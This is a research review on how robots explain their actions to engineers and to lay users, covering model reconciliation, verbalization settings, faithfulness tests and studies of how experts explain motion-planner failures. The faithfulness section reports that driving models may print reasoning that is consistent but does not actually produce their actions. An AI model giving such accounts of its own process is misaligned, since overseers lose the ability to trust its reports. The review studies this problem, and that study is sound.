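# What engineers and lay users need from robot explanations

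## What a robot explanation is and who receives it

A robot explanation is the reason a robot, or software attached to it, gives a person for something the robot did, plans to do or failed to do. It can come as speech, text, a picture or a gesture. Research on robot explanations draws on explainable AI, which mostly tries to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, and on human-robot interaction, the study of how people work and live with robots. People want explanations from a robot so they can repair it, work safely beside it or settle who was at fault after an accident, and one explanation seldom serves all these purposes.

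Suppose a household robot with a wheeled base and one arm has to put a full mug on a kitchen shelf. It rolls up, raises the arm, stops, and lowers the arm again. A lay user, meaning someone who uses, supervises or lives beside a robot without training in robotics or AI, can act on this explanation: "A chair is blocking me. Move the chair and I can reach the shelf." An engineer, meaning someone who builds, programs or debugs robots, can act on a more technical one: the motion planner, the software that computes an arm path within constraints such as avoiding collisions, found no path within its five-second limit. Holding the mug upright cuts the arm's reach at shelf height to 70 centimetres, but a 10-centimetre safety margin around the chair keeps the base 75 centimetres from the shelf. A path exists if the margin is reduced to 5 centimetres.

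Both answers are true. The lay user cannot edit the safety margin, and an engineer who only moved the chair would not fix the setting that will cause the next failure.

*Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han et al., 2019) describes a similar failure in a robot that has to pick up an object. The planner finds no inverse kinematics solution, meaning no set of joint angles that would put the gripper where it has to be. Reaching therefore fails, which causes grabbing and then the whole grasp to fail, and the software must choose the level at which to report the problem. In the paper's example, an expert operator reads "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found" and a bystander hears "I could not reach the object." Both messages use words their recipients know but give them little to act on. The bystander does not learn what to move, and the expert does not learn which constraint ruled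 the solutions out.

### Where in the robot the reason lies

A conventional robot divides its work among modules, and a fault in any of them could make the arm stop short of the shelf. Perception turns camera images into objects with positions, and may have mistaken a shadow for a chair. Task planning picks the steps and their order, and may have sent the robot to the shelf before clearing the way. Motion planning computes the path. Control turns the path into motor commands, and a worn joint may lag behind them. Someone watching from across the kitchen couldn't tell these faults apart. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) adds two more modules for self-driving cars: localisation, which estimates the car's own position, and system management, which includes the event recorder. Because each module passes its output to another, software can log that output,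 and an engineer can trace a failure to the module where it began.

An end-to-end learned policy has fewer separate parts to inspect for an explanation. A policy is the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does, and "end-to-end" means that a single trained system does the entire mapping. The leading kind is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start from a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works in this area. In the single-network designs it describes, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, the model computes π(A | o), the probability of a short run of future actions A given an observation o made up of images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. When the network outputs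 actions that stop the arm, there is no separate planner to report that it found no path and no list of constraints to print.

Hierarchical models are more open because they produce an intermediate step that a person can read. A first network produces this step, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn on the camera image, and a second network carries it out. Dual-system models also have two parts, but these are linked by a set of internal numbers that nobody can read directly. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, point out that tools built for looking inside language models transfer poorly to robot models because the outputs are movements instead of readable words, and because checking the effect of an internal change means running the robot again.

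### Forms of explanation

Five forms recur in the literature.

| Form | What it gives | The shelf case |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | An answer to "why this and not that?" | "I stopped instead of reaching over the chair because the mug would have tipped." |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different | "Without the chair there, I would have reached the shelf." |
| Feature importance | How much each input counted | "Chair position 70%, shelf height 20%, mug 10%." |
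| Decision tree | The chain of tests that led to the outcome | "Path clear? No. Other approach? No. Stop." |
| Plain-language reason | A cause or purpose in everyday words | "The chair is in my way." |

Terminology for explanations varies. Omeiza and colleagues classify both "what if" and "how to" questions under counterfactual explanation, and they call feature importance "input influence". They also describe a tree-based method for answering "why" and "what if" questions about collision risk, and list developers as its audience.

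For a learned robot policy, feature importance usually concerns parts of the camera image. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) masks regions of the image to estimate how much each one influences the predicted action. It then calculates how much of that influence falls on things irrelevant to the task, which predicts how well the policy performs under new conditions. It would be important for an engineer to learn that the shelf robot was reacting to the wallpaper, but the person waiting for the mug would not know what to do about it.

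Even a simple reason may not be the one the user wants. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) imagine a user who asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot go to the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If the user asks why, the robot could give a cause, such as that a younger brother drank the cold one this morning, or a purpose, such as saving the cold one for when the user goes out later. Both answer the question "why?", so the robot has to work out which one the user is after.

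Explanations of the same form can be for different people. "Move the chair" and "cut the margin to 5 centimetres" both rest on counterfactuals, but they differ in vocabulary, in what the listener can change, and in level of detail, meaning how much an explanation says and how specifically.

### Faithfulness, understanding and trust

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports the process that actually produced the behaviour. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer, and define a strict test of faithfulness. The tester changes the written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" and leaves the camera image alone. If the written reasoning really produces the action, the car's path now turns right. Training a model against this test is impractical, so the researchers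 instead check whether five pairs of steps agree, on the way from image to scene description to justification to decision to path. A faithful model must pass all five checks, but an unfaithful one can pass them too, because it may write a consistent story while computing the action another way.

Foutter and colleagues also compared two versions of a driving model called Alpamayo, before and after further training by reinforcement learning, on 200 samples. The later version often predicted the path better even where an annotator judged its reasoning unchanged or worse. The sample is small, and they call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, but the result is enough to show that better driving does not guarantee that the reasoning printed beside it is sound. *LM-X* (2026) gives a similar warning about a robot policy that outputs its predicted progress, next event and uncertainty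 with every action. These signals are easy to read, but they may rest on incidental cues such as camera motion or whether a hand is visible.

A lay user may need a less faithful explanation than an engineer does. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that people who are affected by a system, but neither build nor operate it, mainly need to know how different inputs would have changed the result. Their example is the function x² − y², which infinitely many algorithms compute. Someone who only wants to know what happens when x grows doesn't need to know which one is running. Zhou and Danks even allow descriptions that are not strictly true. By that standard, "move the chair" is a good explanation if moving the chair works, whatever went on inside the robot. It is a bad one if moving the chair doesn't help, as can happen when a language model notices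 a chair and writes a plausible sentence about it. An engineer needs to know the real process in order to change it.

Explanations are supposed to improve a person's mental model, the picture that person has of how the robot works and what it can do. Researchers measure this in two ways, which can give different results. Perceived understanding is how well people think they understand the robot; actual understanding is how well they answer questions about it or predict its behavior. Suppose the lay user hears about the chair, feels satisfied, and then puts a laundry basket in the same spot, expecting the robot to manage. Their perceived understanding is high, but their actual understanding is low. In *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) argue that social robots built on large pretrained models risk creating a similar gap,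 because the models produce fluent, persuasive explanations that are often generic. This is a position paper without an experiment, but satisfaction ratings alone would miss the risk it describes.

Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, use Lee and See's common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's real reliability. If a robot drops one mug in ten, a lay user who hands it crystal trusts it too much, and one who will not let it carry a plastic cup probably trusts it too little. An explanation that raises trust in an unreliable robot therefore makes matters worse. Reliance is behaviour that depends on the robot, such as following its advice or leaving it unwatched. People can rely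 on a robot they distrust, for instance because their hands are full, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace observing what they do. One behavioural measure is inappropriate compliance, the share of a robot's wrong advice that people accept.

### What the surveys cover

Reviews of the field suggest that researchers have seldom adapted explanations to the people receiving them. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, examined 62 papers published since 2008. Only 10% tailored explanations to the user, and another 6% to both the user and the situation. About a third had no evaluation. Trust and transparency were the usual goals, while three papers aimed to help with debugging. The debugging figure is low partly because the review covers robots and software agents that explain themselves to lay users, and excludes work on interpreting machine-learning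 models.

Sakai and Nagai similarly set aside standard explainable AI because, in their view, it produces information meant for debugging by experts, which may mean little to anyone else. Their survey leaves out engineers and concentrates on robots that live close to people. They argue that the right level of detail for these robots' explanations depends on what the user already knows and how much trust the user and robot have built. A later review, *Explainable goal-driven agents and robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023), stresses transparency, understandability and continual learning.

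The systematic review *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024, IEEE Access) selected 22 papers from 803 search results. Eighteen used only simulation. Sixteen dealt with navigation and eight with manipulation, the skill that fails in the shelf case. The methods include reading the robot's logs, comparing Q-values (learned estimates of the future reward of taking an action in a given situation), and model reconciliation, which corrects only the parts of the listener's mental model that make the robot's plan look wrong. The review found no agreement on what counts as an explanation, and half of the papers proposed no way to evaluate theirs, so the field can offer many techniques but little knowledge of whom they help.

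### Who receives the explanation

Omeiza and colleagues sort the people around a self-driving car into three classes. Class A covers end users and society: passengers, pedestrians, other road users and the "auxiliary driver" who may take part in the driving. Class B covers the technical groups: developers and repair technicians. Class C covers regulators, system auditors, accident investigators and insurers. For the shelf robot, class A would be the household and its visitors, class B the manufacturer's programmers and repair staff, and class C the insurer who wants to know why the mug fell on someone's foot. The transparency standard IEEE 7001 uses five groups instead of three.

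The classes are broad. An auxiliary driver may have far more practice with the car than a pedestrian does, and a technician who replaces motors may never open the planner's settings. It helps to treat operators as a separate group, meaning people who are trained to run or supervise a particular robot but did not build it. "Expert" is even less precise. When a study's experts are students or survey respondents with some knowledge of AI or robotics, "technical participants" describes them better, because nobody has shown that they want what working engineers want.

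Omeiza and colleagues also write that lay users may be satisfied with a friendly explanation that needs little background, while developers and engineers would prefer fine detail in technical terms. Their only support for this is a citation of Zhou and Danks, whose paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. Zhou and Danks also make a slightly different claim. They distinguish kinds of understanding: which inputs make a difference, what the system is for and when it works, and how its internal process runs. They assign these by a person's goals, so a householder who wants to know how the planner works counts as an engineer for this purpose. Their argument does not imply that lay users want less detail overall.

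Such untested assumptions are common in the area. Of the 20 works that Omeiza and colleagues classify in their overview, 12 rest only on what they call "unvalidated guidelines", meaning the researchers' own experience without user studies to back it. That engineers want detail and lay users want simplicity is a plausible hypothesis, but the shelf case was invented to illustrate this contrast, so it isn't evidence for it. Testing the hypothesis requires studying both engineers and lay users.

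## Formal models of fitting an explanation to its listener

Planning researchers have formalized the idea of fitting an explanation to its listener. They start from what a particular listener believes instead of sorting people into lay users and engineers. A robot that knows which of its facts a person lacks can calculate which of them to mention.

### Model reconciliation

Earlier planning software explained its plans using only its own facts and rules. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this a "soliloquy", though they accept that it may suit an expert "debugger" who knows the robot's inner workings. Most people's understanding of the task differs from the robot's model of it, and in this theory an explanation corrects that understanding.

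A model here consists of the starting facts, the goal and the available actions, each with its preconditions, effects and cost. The cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan cannot reach the goal. A plan is optimal if no other plan in the same model costs less. The method then has four steps:

1. Take the robot's model, M_R, and the listener's version of it, M_H.
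2. Take the robot's plan π*, which is optimal in M_R.
3. Check π* against M_H. If the listener's model contains a cheaper plan, the robot's choice looks like a mistake.
4. Search for corrections to M_H, each of which adds an item from M_R or deletes one that M_R lacks, until π* is optimal in the corrected model M′.

An explanation is complete when it corrects the listener's model enough that no plan in that model is cheaper than the robot's. Formally, C(π*, M′) = C*(M′), where π* is the robot's plan, M′ is the listener's corrected model, C(π*, M′) is the cost of the robot's plan in that model, and C*(M′) is the cost of the cheapest plan in it. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this, so the listener may still be wrong about everything else.

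Suppose a delivery robot takes a 9-minute detour while the listener believes that a 4-minute corridor is open. A third route, through the lobby, normally takes 12 minutes. The robot's model differs from the listener's on three facts: the corridor door is locked, the battery is at 60% rather than the 90% the listener assumes, and the lobby floor is wet, which slows that route to 14 minutes. Either battery level is enough for any of the routes.

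| Corrections the listener hears | Corridor | Detour | Lobby | Detour optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 min | 9 min | 12 min | No |
| Battery | 4 min | 9 min | 12 min | No |
| Wet floor | 4 min | 9 min | 14 min | No |
| Battery and wet floor | 4 min | 9 min | 14 min | No |
| Locked door | Impossible | 9 min | 12 min | Yes |
| All three | Impossible | 9 min | 14 min | Yes |

Before the explanation, the detour costs 9 in the listener's model and the best plan costs 4. Once she knows about the door, the best plan also costs 9, so the detour is optimal. "The corridor door is locked" is therefore the minimally complete explanation, and mentioning the battery and the floor is unnecessary. A cruder method, the plan patch, reports only the differences that concern actions in the plan. It could mention the battery, which the robot uses on the detour, and leave out the door, which the robot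 never reaches.

The number of corrections a listener needs depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues simulated listeners by deleting random parts of the robot's model. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the two models, two or three corrections were enough, but in logistics problems with five differences, the listener needed four or all five. The search is slow because every added difference doubles the number of possible combinations of corrections. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

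What a user learns later can also undo a short explanation. The Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Its "tuck" action does both. A user who sees no point in tucking only needs to learn that driving requires a tucked arm. But if she later finds out that driving also requires a lowered torso, and doesn't know that tucking lowers it, the plan will look wrong to her again. To prevent this, the robot can give a minimally monotonic explanation, the shortest one that no later correction to the user's understanding can undo. Here, that means telling her both that tucking lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso. Someone who lives with a robot for years will keep learning about it, so this longer explanation may serve a household better than the shortest one.

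*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that one plan can have several minimal explanations, which users value differently even though the theory treats them as equivalent. Size alone therefore doesn't determine which explanation to give, either.

### An empty explanation for the engineer

Now suppose the listener is an engineer who saw the caretaker lock the door. In her model, the corridor is already impassable and the detour is optimal, so the minimally complete explanation is the empty set. She may not know about the battery or the wet floor, but neither would change her ranking of the routes.

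She still wants to know how the robot detected the lock. It may have pushed against the door, received a signal from the building's access system, or seen on camera that the door was shut and inferred that it was locked. If it relied on the camera, it may take the same detour tomorrow when the door is closed but unlocked. Model reconciliation doesn't answer her question because it covers only what the beliefs are, not where they came from.

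In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) have a category for the question asked by the engineer at the locked door. They separate explanations of how a system used its inputs from explanations that also cover how it acquired the knowledge behind the decision. They place model reconciliation among the tools for a good user experience, where in their view a plausible explanation can be better than a true one. But anyone correcting faults needs to know whether the explanation comes from the decision process itself. Their argument is conceptual and untested by experiment, but it fits the engineer's case.

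It is slightly unfair to the original theory, though, because Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's model. The robot cannot blame a wet floor just because people would readily accept that reason. The explanation therefore matches the robot's beliefs, but it omits the computation. Any correct planner with the same facts and costs would avoid the locked corridor, whichever algorithm it ran, as in Zhou and Danks's x² − y² example.

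### Tests of model reconciliation with people

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), the same group tested the theory in a mock search-and-rescue task. They first put 22 students in the robot's place. Each student saw the true map of a rubble-filled building and a teammate's outdated map, and had to annotate the outdated one so that the teammate would accept 12 plans as correct and optimal. The twelve students with no limit on length mostly marked every difference. The ten told to use as little information as necessary mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

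People can evidently explain in this way, but they did not keep their explanations brief by default. Listing every difference between the maps may have seemed reasonable because there were few. The students were also surer that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some also compared the plan's cost with that of the alternatives, a comparison that listeners make for themselves in the theory.

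In the second study, 27 participants aged 19 to 31 played the robot's supervisor. They won 50 points for judging correctly whether a plan was optimal or merely workable and lost 20 for a wrong judgement. Asking for an explanation took 5 points off their score. Those who asked for explanations mostly judged correctly, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Everyone could ask for explanations, so the study could not measure how much the explanations improved judgement. Every plan in the game would have worked, so the study did not test whether the same explanations would have raised trust in a plan that would fail.

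The result that fits the theory least well is that participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their own map. Under the theory, such plans need no explanation. The researchers attribute the requests to scoring that rewarded caution and to people being imperfect planners. The theory assumes that a listener with the right facts will find the best plan as reliably as the robot does. But someone who knows about the locked door may still not see that the detour is faster than going through the lobby. Telling her that the detour takes 9 minutes and the lobby route 12 would help, even though she had no facts wrong.

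A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what people expect, but in the second study this nearly tripled the cost of its plans. The robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while the plans people expected had a cost of 16 and needed none. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites studies with maps like these as evidence that model reconciliation is natural and effective. The studies support the claim that young adults, many of them students, can understand corrections to a map, but neither study compared engineers with lay users.

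### Finding the least detail that answers an objection

*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) drops the earlier assumption that the robot knows the listener's model exactly. It arranges the models a listener might hold in a lattice, a branching order from detailed to abstract. The robot's full model is at the bottom. Each step up removes one kind of fact, and the top is the simplest model a lay user might hold.

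The main example is a planetary rover that may sample rock only when its battery is above 75%, so it first drives back to its lander to recharge. An observer objects that it could drive straight to the rock. An alternative that the listener expected, such as driving straight to the rock, is called a foil.

The method first keeps only the models in which the foil would work, since a person who proposes it presumably believes it would. This excludes every model that contains the 75% rule. The method then takes the most abstract of the remaining models, because an answer that convinces the least informed listener also convinces anyone who knows more. Finally, it searches for the facts that make the foil fail with the fewest corrections to the listener's model. Here the 75% rule is enough, so the rover need not explain its other battery thresholds or its storage space. In another rover problem,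 the smallest answer took 2 corrections, while explaining everything took 55.

Finding the smallest answer is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every large case. Sreedharan and colleagues also tried a greedy search, which repeatedly picks the fact that defeats the most remaining objections for its cost. On rover problems with four objections, the greedy search cut the average time from 204 seconds to 49 but made the explanations about 5% more costly.

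They also demonstrated the approach on a Fetch robot that puts away groceries and asks a person to place the sugar jar on a high shelf. A naive user asks why the robot doesn't do this itself and is told that it cannot reach the shelf. An expert suggests grasping the jar low down and is told that this would cause a collision with the table. The level of detail depends on the listener's question, so a naive user who suggested the same grasp would get the expert's answer, and an expert who asked vaguely would hear only that the shelf is out of reach.

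More expertise can also make an explanation shorter, even when it is more specific. In another of their examples, a mission-control operator hears that a Mars robot needs a new battery pack to watch a sandstorm for 30 minutes without interruption. The robot's lead designer only needs to hear which pack it is carrying, because the designer already knows what that pack can't do.

The method works only if the listener's model is incomplete but contains nothing false. It can handle someone who has never thought about door locks, but not someone who wrongly believes the door is open. Sreedharan and colleagues measured the length of the explanations and the time needed to compute them, but did not test them on people.

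### One route at two settings

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, take a simpler approach to level of detail. Their robot escorts visitors and carries objects through connected university buildings, and describes its routes in words. It doesn't model what the listener believes. Someone chooses a setting on three scales, which together make up the "verbalization space":

- Abstraction sets the vocabulary, in four levels from map coordinates, through distances and turns, to named rooms and corridors.
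- Specificity sets the amount: one statement for the whole route, one for each floor, or one for each stretch.
- Locality sets the part of the route: all of it, one floor or building, or the area around a landmark.

The paper gives two descriptions of one trip, from office 3201 to office 7416, each using one of the 36 possible settings. For a researcher who wants every stretch of the route described by its landmarks, the robot lists its starting office, the first corridor, the elevator to the seventh floor, a bridge, a kitchen, another corridor and the destination. For a person walking with the robot who wants a brief account of one floor, it produces "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

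The researcher's description mentions the kitchen, while the companion's gives distances to the centimetre. This is odd because elsewhere in the paper Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that researchers might want exact coordinates and other people room numbers. Both pairings are illustrations that the paper does not test on listeners. For the evaluation, the team generated descriptions of 24 routes at every setting and counted the words. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, and the briefest averaged 10 to 18. The software clearly varies its output, but word counts do not measure which listeners benefit.

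The scales are still useful because they separate technical vocabulary from quantity. A short sentence can be full of figures, and a long one can use only everyday words like "kitchen", so "engineers want more detail" could mean that they want more technical language or a longer explanation. Han and colleagues add that one person may want both levels, starting with a quick answer and asking for more if it isn't enough. However, none of this ensures that an explanation gives the reason for the robot's behavior. Even a narration that names every room on the 9-minute detour may not mention the locked door that caused it.

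### The designer as a party to the explanation

*Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) treats the engineer who designed a robot as part of what its user needs explained. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a flag, and its designer wants the user to see advertisements on the way. The designer turns the robot to face left and narrows a passage with boxes, so that the best route passes the ads. Telling the user that the robot is too wide for the passage would be true, but it leaves out that the designer narrowed the passage to route the robot past the ads.

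Their framework therefore adds a second part to the explanation used in model reconciliation. The first part still corrects the user's model until the robot's plan is optimal in it. The second part shows that every optimal plan in the present surroundings also serves the designer's goal, and gives a counterfactual that identifies which of the designer's choices would have had to be different for an optimal plan to miss the ads. The counterfactual may not exist, for instance if the surroundings already served the designer's goal before the designer changed them. Because designers may prefer to keep their goals hidden, Caglar and colleagues expect the explanations to come from separate software that works for the user.

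They tested this on 120 lay participants recruited online and split into three equal groups. One group received no explanations, one received robot explanations, and one received both robot and designer explanations. In six scenarios, participants accepted the robot's route past the ads or chose another. Their pay was fixed, so they weren't paid more for the time the ads took.

| | No explanation | Robot only | Robot and designer |
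|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust in the robot | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mean trust in the designer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Chose a route the robot could not pass, where one was on offer | 45.8% | 24.2% | 30.9% |

The results support ordinary model reconciliation, as robot explanations nearly halved the choice of impassable routes. Surprisingly, fewer participants chose the ad-free route after designer explanations than after robot explanations. The figures were 18.3% and 55.8% when the only other option was the ad route, and 9.2% and 35% when there was also an impassable third route.

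So people who learned that the designer was steering them trusted the designer more and went along with the steering. Caglar and colleagues think that the few seconds each ad took were too few to matter, and that participants understood the designer's goal so well that they tried to help. One participant worried that avoiding the ads might mean "failing the brief". This interpretation is plausible for a paid online task, but the same explanations might work differently on someone whose own robot was wasting their time.

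### Where the models stop

Model reconciliation needs an estimate of what the listener believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot has this estimate, because it would be cumbersome for people to supply their entire mental model. The estimate can also be wrong. If the robot wrongly assumes that the listener knows about the door, for example, it computes an empty explanation and says nothing.

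When the robot doesn't know what its listener knows, it can look for one explanation that works for several possible listeners, or use dialogue to find where the listener's knowledge differs from its own. Some systems estimate a listener's knowledge during use. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the listener's question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. For example, "Why not the corridor?" becomes a problem in which the robot has to use the corridor, which has no solution because the door is locked. All these methods still need the robot to have an explicit list of facts and actions to compare with the listener's, which an end-to-end learned policy lacks.

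A harder problem for engineers is that the theory assumes the robot's model is correct. Suppose the door is open, but the robot misreads a reflection in the glass and concludes that it is locked. "The door is locked" still meets the definition of a minimally complete explanation, even though it replaces the listener's true belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the listener could negotiate and have the robot's model updated instead, but they do not develop the idea.

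The theory does not cover bugs in the planner. If the robot's map also contains a 6-minute route through the loading bay, but a programming error makes the route search skip it, then the detour is not optimal even in the robot's own model, so by definition there is nothing to reconcile. Software that failed to check this could mislead a listener who has never heard of the loading bay. It would tell her about the locked door, the detour would become the best plan she knew of, and the search for an explanation would stop there. The bug would stay hidden even though everything she heard was true.

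Badly tuned parameters raise a similar difficulty. For the robot that could not put the mug on the shelf, a task-level model would contain only the fact that the shelf is out of reach. The most detailed model in the grocery demonstration includes grasps and arm paths, but it records only whether a path is free of collisions, and a safety margin would be inside the software that decides this. If programmers added the margin to the model, the robot could tell the engineer that it is 10 centimetres, but not that 5 would be better. The theory compares the listener's model with the robot's and has no standard for judging the robot's own setting to be wrong, so the failure causes that experts list have to come from outside the theory.

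## What engineers want explained

The reasons experts give for motion planner failures include software bugs and badly chosen settings, which model reconciliation cannot report. Brandão, Canal and colleagues collected such reasons with an online questionnaire in *How experts explain motion planner output* (2021). They sent it to motion-planning experts they knew, who passed it on to others, and stopped recruiting once new answers added few new ideas. Two of the 31 respondents had less than a year's experience and answered only the background questions. The other 29 were eleven PhD students, ten postdocs, five faculty members, two undergraduates and one person from industry, with a median of four years in motion planning.

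These people use or develop planners, so they know the failures firsthand. But nearly all of them were at universities, and few are likely to have had to restart a stopped production line.

### What the experts wanted to know

The study identified five things that a motion planner might have to explain:

- failure, or why it found no path
- unexpected motion, or why it chose path A and not path B
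- computation time, or why the search took so long
- cost, or why the path does not score better on whatever the planner minimizes, such as energy use
- constraint conflict, or why two requirements cannot both hold

Two of the five topics, failure and unexpected motion, came from the questionnaire, and a lay user might ask about them too. Respondents added computation time and cost when asked what else needed explaining. The researchers inferred the fifth, constraint conflict, from complaints about a sample explanation. Nobody ranked the topics, so the study doesn't show which one a developer should work on first.

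Brandão and colleagues sorted the reasons respondents gave into types. Method-centred explanations cite the planner as the cause, and problem-centred ones cite the task, the surroundings or the robot's body. A third type consists of pictures.

| Type | Examples from respondents | Ways to find the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Method-centred | Too little time, a poor starting guess, a wrong setting, a software bug | Run the planner again with other settings, read the code |
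| Problem-centred | The object is too far away, the surroundings are cluttered, constraints conflict | Run the planner again on a changed problem, examine the motion |
| Visualization-centred | Show where the expected path becomes impossible | Examine the motion |

Respondents gave most of the method-centred explanations when asked for typical reasons for failure or unexpected motion. When asked which explanations would be useful if a planner produced them automatically, they gave many problem-centred ones and most of the ideas for pictures. Brandão and colleagues conclude that useful explanations should centre on the problem and use intuitive terms such as "cluttered". But the paper gives no counts for this contrast, and some respondents may have just avoided repeating their earlier answers.

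One respondent's example, "need the object 2 cm closer", would make sense to anyone in the kitchen, which suggests that engineers don't always want technical language. This fits Zhou and Danks's view that needs depend on goals. An expert who just wants the robot to pick something up may need the same sentence as a lay user.

Concrete examples produced reasons that had not come up before. Respondents saw two paths for a simulated Toyota robot and had to say why a planner might return path A although path B was optimal. They suggested chance, an object hidden from view and too few random samples. Some answered that A had a lower path cost or was safer, which contradicted the premise. The researchers took the variety as a sign that each application may need its own study of what people want explained.

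### Explaining by solving the problem again

A large share of the experts said they would investigate a failure by relaxing or removing constraints and running the planner again. Software can automate this. It changes something about the problem or the planner, solves again, and reports a change that produces the desired result. For the robot that could not put the mug on the shelf, suppose that the arm could reach 80 centimetres if it were free to tilt the mug:

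| Change | Arm's reach | Base's distance from shelf | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 cm | 75 cm | Fails |
| Time limit raised from 5 to 60 seconds | 70 cm | 75 cm | Fails |
| Mug may tilt | 80 cm | 75 cm | Succeeds, but spills |
| Safety margin cut from 10 to 5 cm | 70 cm | 70 cm | Succeeds |

The engineer learns that a smaller margin helps but more time does not. This is a counterfactual explanation that the software has tested, at least in simulation. It does not retrace the original search, so it may still fail to explain why the planner behaved as it did.

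*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, a companion paper by the same group (Brandão, Canal and colleagues), gives the algorithms behind four explanations that the experts then criticized.

The first concerned a robot that went round one side of a table to reach a shelf when the user expected it to go round the other. Its sampling-based planner had ten seconds to try random positions, link them into a path and keep improving that path. The software ran the planner again with a much longer limit and stopped it when a path close to the expected one appeared, after about 30 seconds. The explanation was that the planner had too little time and would have found the expected path in 30 seconds. Three respondents wanted to know why that path took longer to find, for example because of a narrow passage. As one put it, "runtime is usually a symptom, not a cause of the problem".

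In the second case, the robot approached the handle of a washing machine along a curve instead of from the front. The software compared the two paths and reported that the curve had a lower cost. This comparison doesn't require a second run, but a path that a user draws by hand may be impossible, and the software must then first solve for the nearest feasible one. Respondents asked why the costs differed, for example because turning the base has a lower cost than moving it. One thought the answer would be useful to a new user but trivial to an expert, while another thought a lay user would find the language hard. Experts evidently disagree about what lay users can follow, so their guesses are a poor substitute for asking lay users.

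The third explanation was for a failure. A robot had to grasp a water tap while obeying a speed limit and avoiding collisions, and its optimization-based planner, which starts with a rough path and adjusts it, found no solution. The software tried every subset of the constraints. Whenever it dropped the requirement to reach the tap, it told the planner to bring the hand as close as possible instead. Among the results without collisions, it picked the one with the lowest value of

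C − βn + γd

where C is the cost of the path, n is the number of constraints kept, d is the distance from the hand to the target, and β and γ are positive weights that the designers choose. It reported that the problem would be solvable without the speed limit and with the target 15 centimetres from its original position.

Three respondents wanted to know why the constraints conflicted, and one suggested stating how far the target lay beyond the arm's maximum reach. For the mug, the explanation would be that the margin keeps the base 5 centimetres too far away. Two others asked how many of the possible fixes the explanation should include. The formula gives one, which depends on the weights. A larger γ favours keeping the hand near the tap, even if that means dropping more of the other constraints. The method also gets slow as constraints are added, because each subset of constraints needs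 its own planning run, and three constraints have eight subsets but ten have 1,024.

In the fourth case, an arm had to move from above a table to below it. The planner's starting guess was a straight line between the two positions, and no small adjustment turned it into a feasible path. The software tried random starting guesses until one worked, then reported that the planner would have succeeded with that guess. Most of the critics asked why the planner didn't try other guesses itself. They have a point, although Brandão and colleagues answer that the explanation could still help in debugging or after an accident. If no random guess works, the software can only report that the problem is impossible or hard, because failed attempts don't prove that no path exists.

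The experts' median satisfaction with each of the four explanations was 6 out of 7. They gave a median of 4 when asked whether the planners they normally use provide satisfactory reasons for failure. These ratings reflect how helpful the explanations seemed to the experts, who did not have to use them to repair a planner.

Seven of the 29 respondents said that explanations should be actionable, hinting at what to change. They suggested changes to settings, to an object's position and even to the robot's body. The questionnaire did not ask the other 22 about this, so more of them might have agreed. Three of the four sample explanations already named a change that would work, but respondents still asked for the cause behind it.

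Newer evidence for re-solving comes from AI agents. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) gave four current AI models measurements of a faulty simulated robot and a list of possible causes, but hid the code. The models named the right cause in 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they also received the simulator's output for every possible cause, they were right in 89 to 94. Using their own predictions of that output did not detectably improve their results. The simulator's output makes the task much easier, since the model only has to find the cause whose output matches the measurements. But re-solving gives engineers this same output, so they don't have to imagine what each fault would do.

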